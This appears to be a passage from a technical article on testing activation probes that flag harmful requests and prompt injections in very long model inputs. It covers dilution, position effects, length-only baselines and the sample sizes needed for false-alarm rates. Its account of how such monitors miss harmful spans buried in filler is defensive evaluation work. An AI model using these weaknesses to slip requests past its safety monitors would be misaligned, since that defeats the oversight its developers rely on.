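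With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications, the original probes flagged 22% of the harmless look-alikes instead of 98%. A low false positive rate at one strict threshold can hide a shortcut that reappears when a developer lowers the threshold, for instance to send more inputs to a second detector.

Length, span size and harmful share can't all vary independently, because the share is the span divided by the length. A complete test needs two series. In one, the harmful span stays at, say, 50 tokens while the filler grows. In the other, the span grows along with the filler, so that the share stays constant. In the earlier example of mean pooling, the score depends only on the share: 50 harmful tokens in 250 and 200,000 in a million both give exactly 0. If detection falls in the second series, dilution can't be the cause, and the activations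 themselves have probably changed. (Refitting the probe on long inputs can then show whether a usable signal remains.)

The effect of position should be tested separately, by placing the same request at the start, middle and end of the same filler. Mean, max and attention pooling don't depend on the order of the token activations, so any difference between positions must come from changes in the activations themselves, either those of the request or those of the filler that follows it. With a moving average or a rolling window, scores could also differ slightly because of effects at the edges of the request.

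Researchers should report the miss rate and the false positive rate for each of several length bands, for example around 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million tokens. This would show the length at which a probe starts to fail, which the Gemini test could not show.

A developer can test many lengths with one run per document, because later text can't affect earlier activations. The scores for the first 10,000 tokens of a million-token document are the same as if the document ended there. With max pooling or rolling windows, the developer only needs to record where each harmless document first crosses the threshold. If 8 of 812 documents cross it within the first 100,000 tokens, the false positive rate at that length is about 1%. The same method works for attacks with the request at the start. Attacks with the request at the end need a new run for each length, and so do probes that read the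 closing markers of the chat format or an appended question.

### A baseline that sees only length

If the harmful and harmless inputs in a test set differ in length, that difference alone can raise or lower a probe's AUROC. Suppose a max-pooled probe's token scores are random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. If each harmful input has 3,000 tokens and each harmless one has 300, the highest score in a pair of them is equally likely to fall on any of the 3,300 tokens, so it falls in the harmful input with probability 3,000/3,300. The probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.91 even though its scores are noise. If the lengths are swapped, its AUROC is 0.09, and the same effect could make a good probe look bad.

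A developer can check whether length alone predicts the labels by fitting a classifier that receives only the number of tokens and, for conversations, the number of turns. If this classifier separates harmful from harmless inputs in the test set well, a high AUROC for the probe is weak evidence that the probe detects harmful intent.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* includes a baseline that needs no language model, a logistic regression on seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of messages so far, and three give the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, close to the probes' results. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86.

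The length-only baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when attack conversations were compared with the same conversations without the attack. It stayed above 0.5 because the attack adds text. In a test with filler, the developer can remove this remaining length difference by trimming the filler until the harmful and harmless versions have the same number of tokens. A length-only baseline then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each matched pair.

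When a length-only baseline scores well, a probe's high score on the same test could come from using length or from detecting harm. Calculating AUROC separately within narrow length bands removes most of this ambiguity, if each band contains both harmful and harmless inputs. The filler-only version is still necessary, because two inputs of equal length can contain very different filler.

### How many inputs a test needs

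Long inputs take a lot of compute, so test sets tend to be small. The figure of 231 long attacks in the Gemini test is a fairly safe inference from the published miss rates. Kramár and colleagues' table of datasets lists 1,718 test prompts, but no whole number of misses out of 1,718 gives their miss rate of 6.06%, whereas 14 out of 231 does.

Wilson's method, which works well for rates near zero, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.1% for the rolling-window probe's miss rate, based on its 7 misses.

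This interval assumes that the 231 attacks are independent, which may be wrong. The team placed requests at three positions, and 231 is three times 77, so the set might be 77 requests that each appear three times. If results for the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 231 attacks would provide as much information as about 115 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1.1% to 8.0%. Splitting the set by position would leave 77 attacks in each group. Even if a probe missed none of them, its miss rate at that position could still be 3.8%.

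False alarms need larger samples because the acceptable rates are much lower. If a detector flags none of n harmless inputs, the highest false positive rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. The attention probe in the Gemini study flagged none of 812 long harmless prompts. This excludes only rates above about 0.37%, more than seven times the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's production system flags.

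| Rate to exclude (at or above) | Harmless inputs needed with no false alarms | Harmless inputs needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 |

These are minimum numbers for each length band. A test with 6,000 inputs confirms a rate below 0.05% only if there are no false alarms. A detector with a true rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would pass that test about 22% of the time.

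A set of 6,000 inputs with 900,000 tokens each contains 5.4 billion tokens. For a linear probe, the developer can save one score per token, about 22 gigabytes in total, instead of over 40 terabytes of activations. The developer can then use these scores to compare mean pooling, max pooling, moving averages and rolling windows without running the model again. An attention probe requires two saved numbers per token for each head.

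A developer can test whether length makes a probe miss more attacks with far fewer requests by using the same requests at every length. Suppose a probe misses 8 of 100 harmful requests when they appear alone and 16 of 100 when they appear inside filler text. If the two sets contain different requests, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if length had no effect. If they contain the same requests, the developer can count how many results changed. If the probe newly misses 9 requests and newly catches 1, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

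Inputs that reuse material are also not independent, and the analysis has to account for this. In the seen-application training data of the prompt-injection study, 445 to 584 attacks per model share 111 to 139 distinct attack-free counterparts. The study calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole user tasks and attacker tasks instead of individual inputs. A long-input test should likewise resample whole requests and filler documents. If one security manual provides the filler for 50 inputs, a false alarm on that manual could be counted as 50 separate errors.

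Variation between training runs is a separate source of uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from different random starting values, and their significance test resamples those values. The test shows whether one design reliably beats another on their test prompts, but not whether the result would hold on a new set of long prompts.
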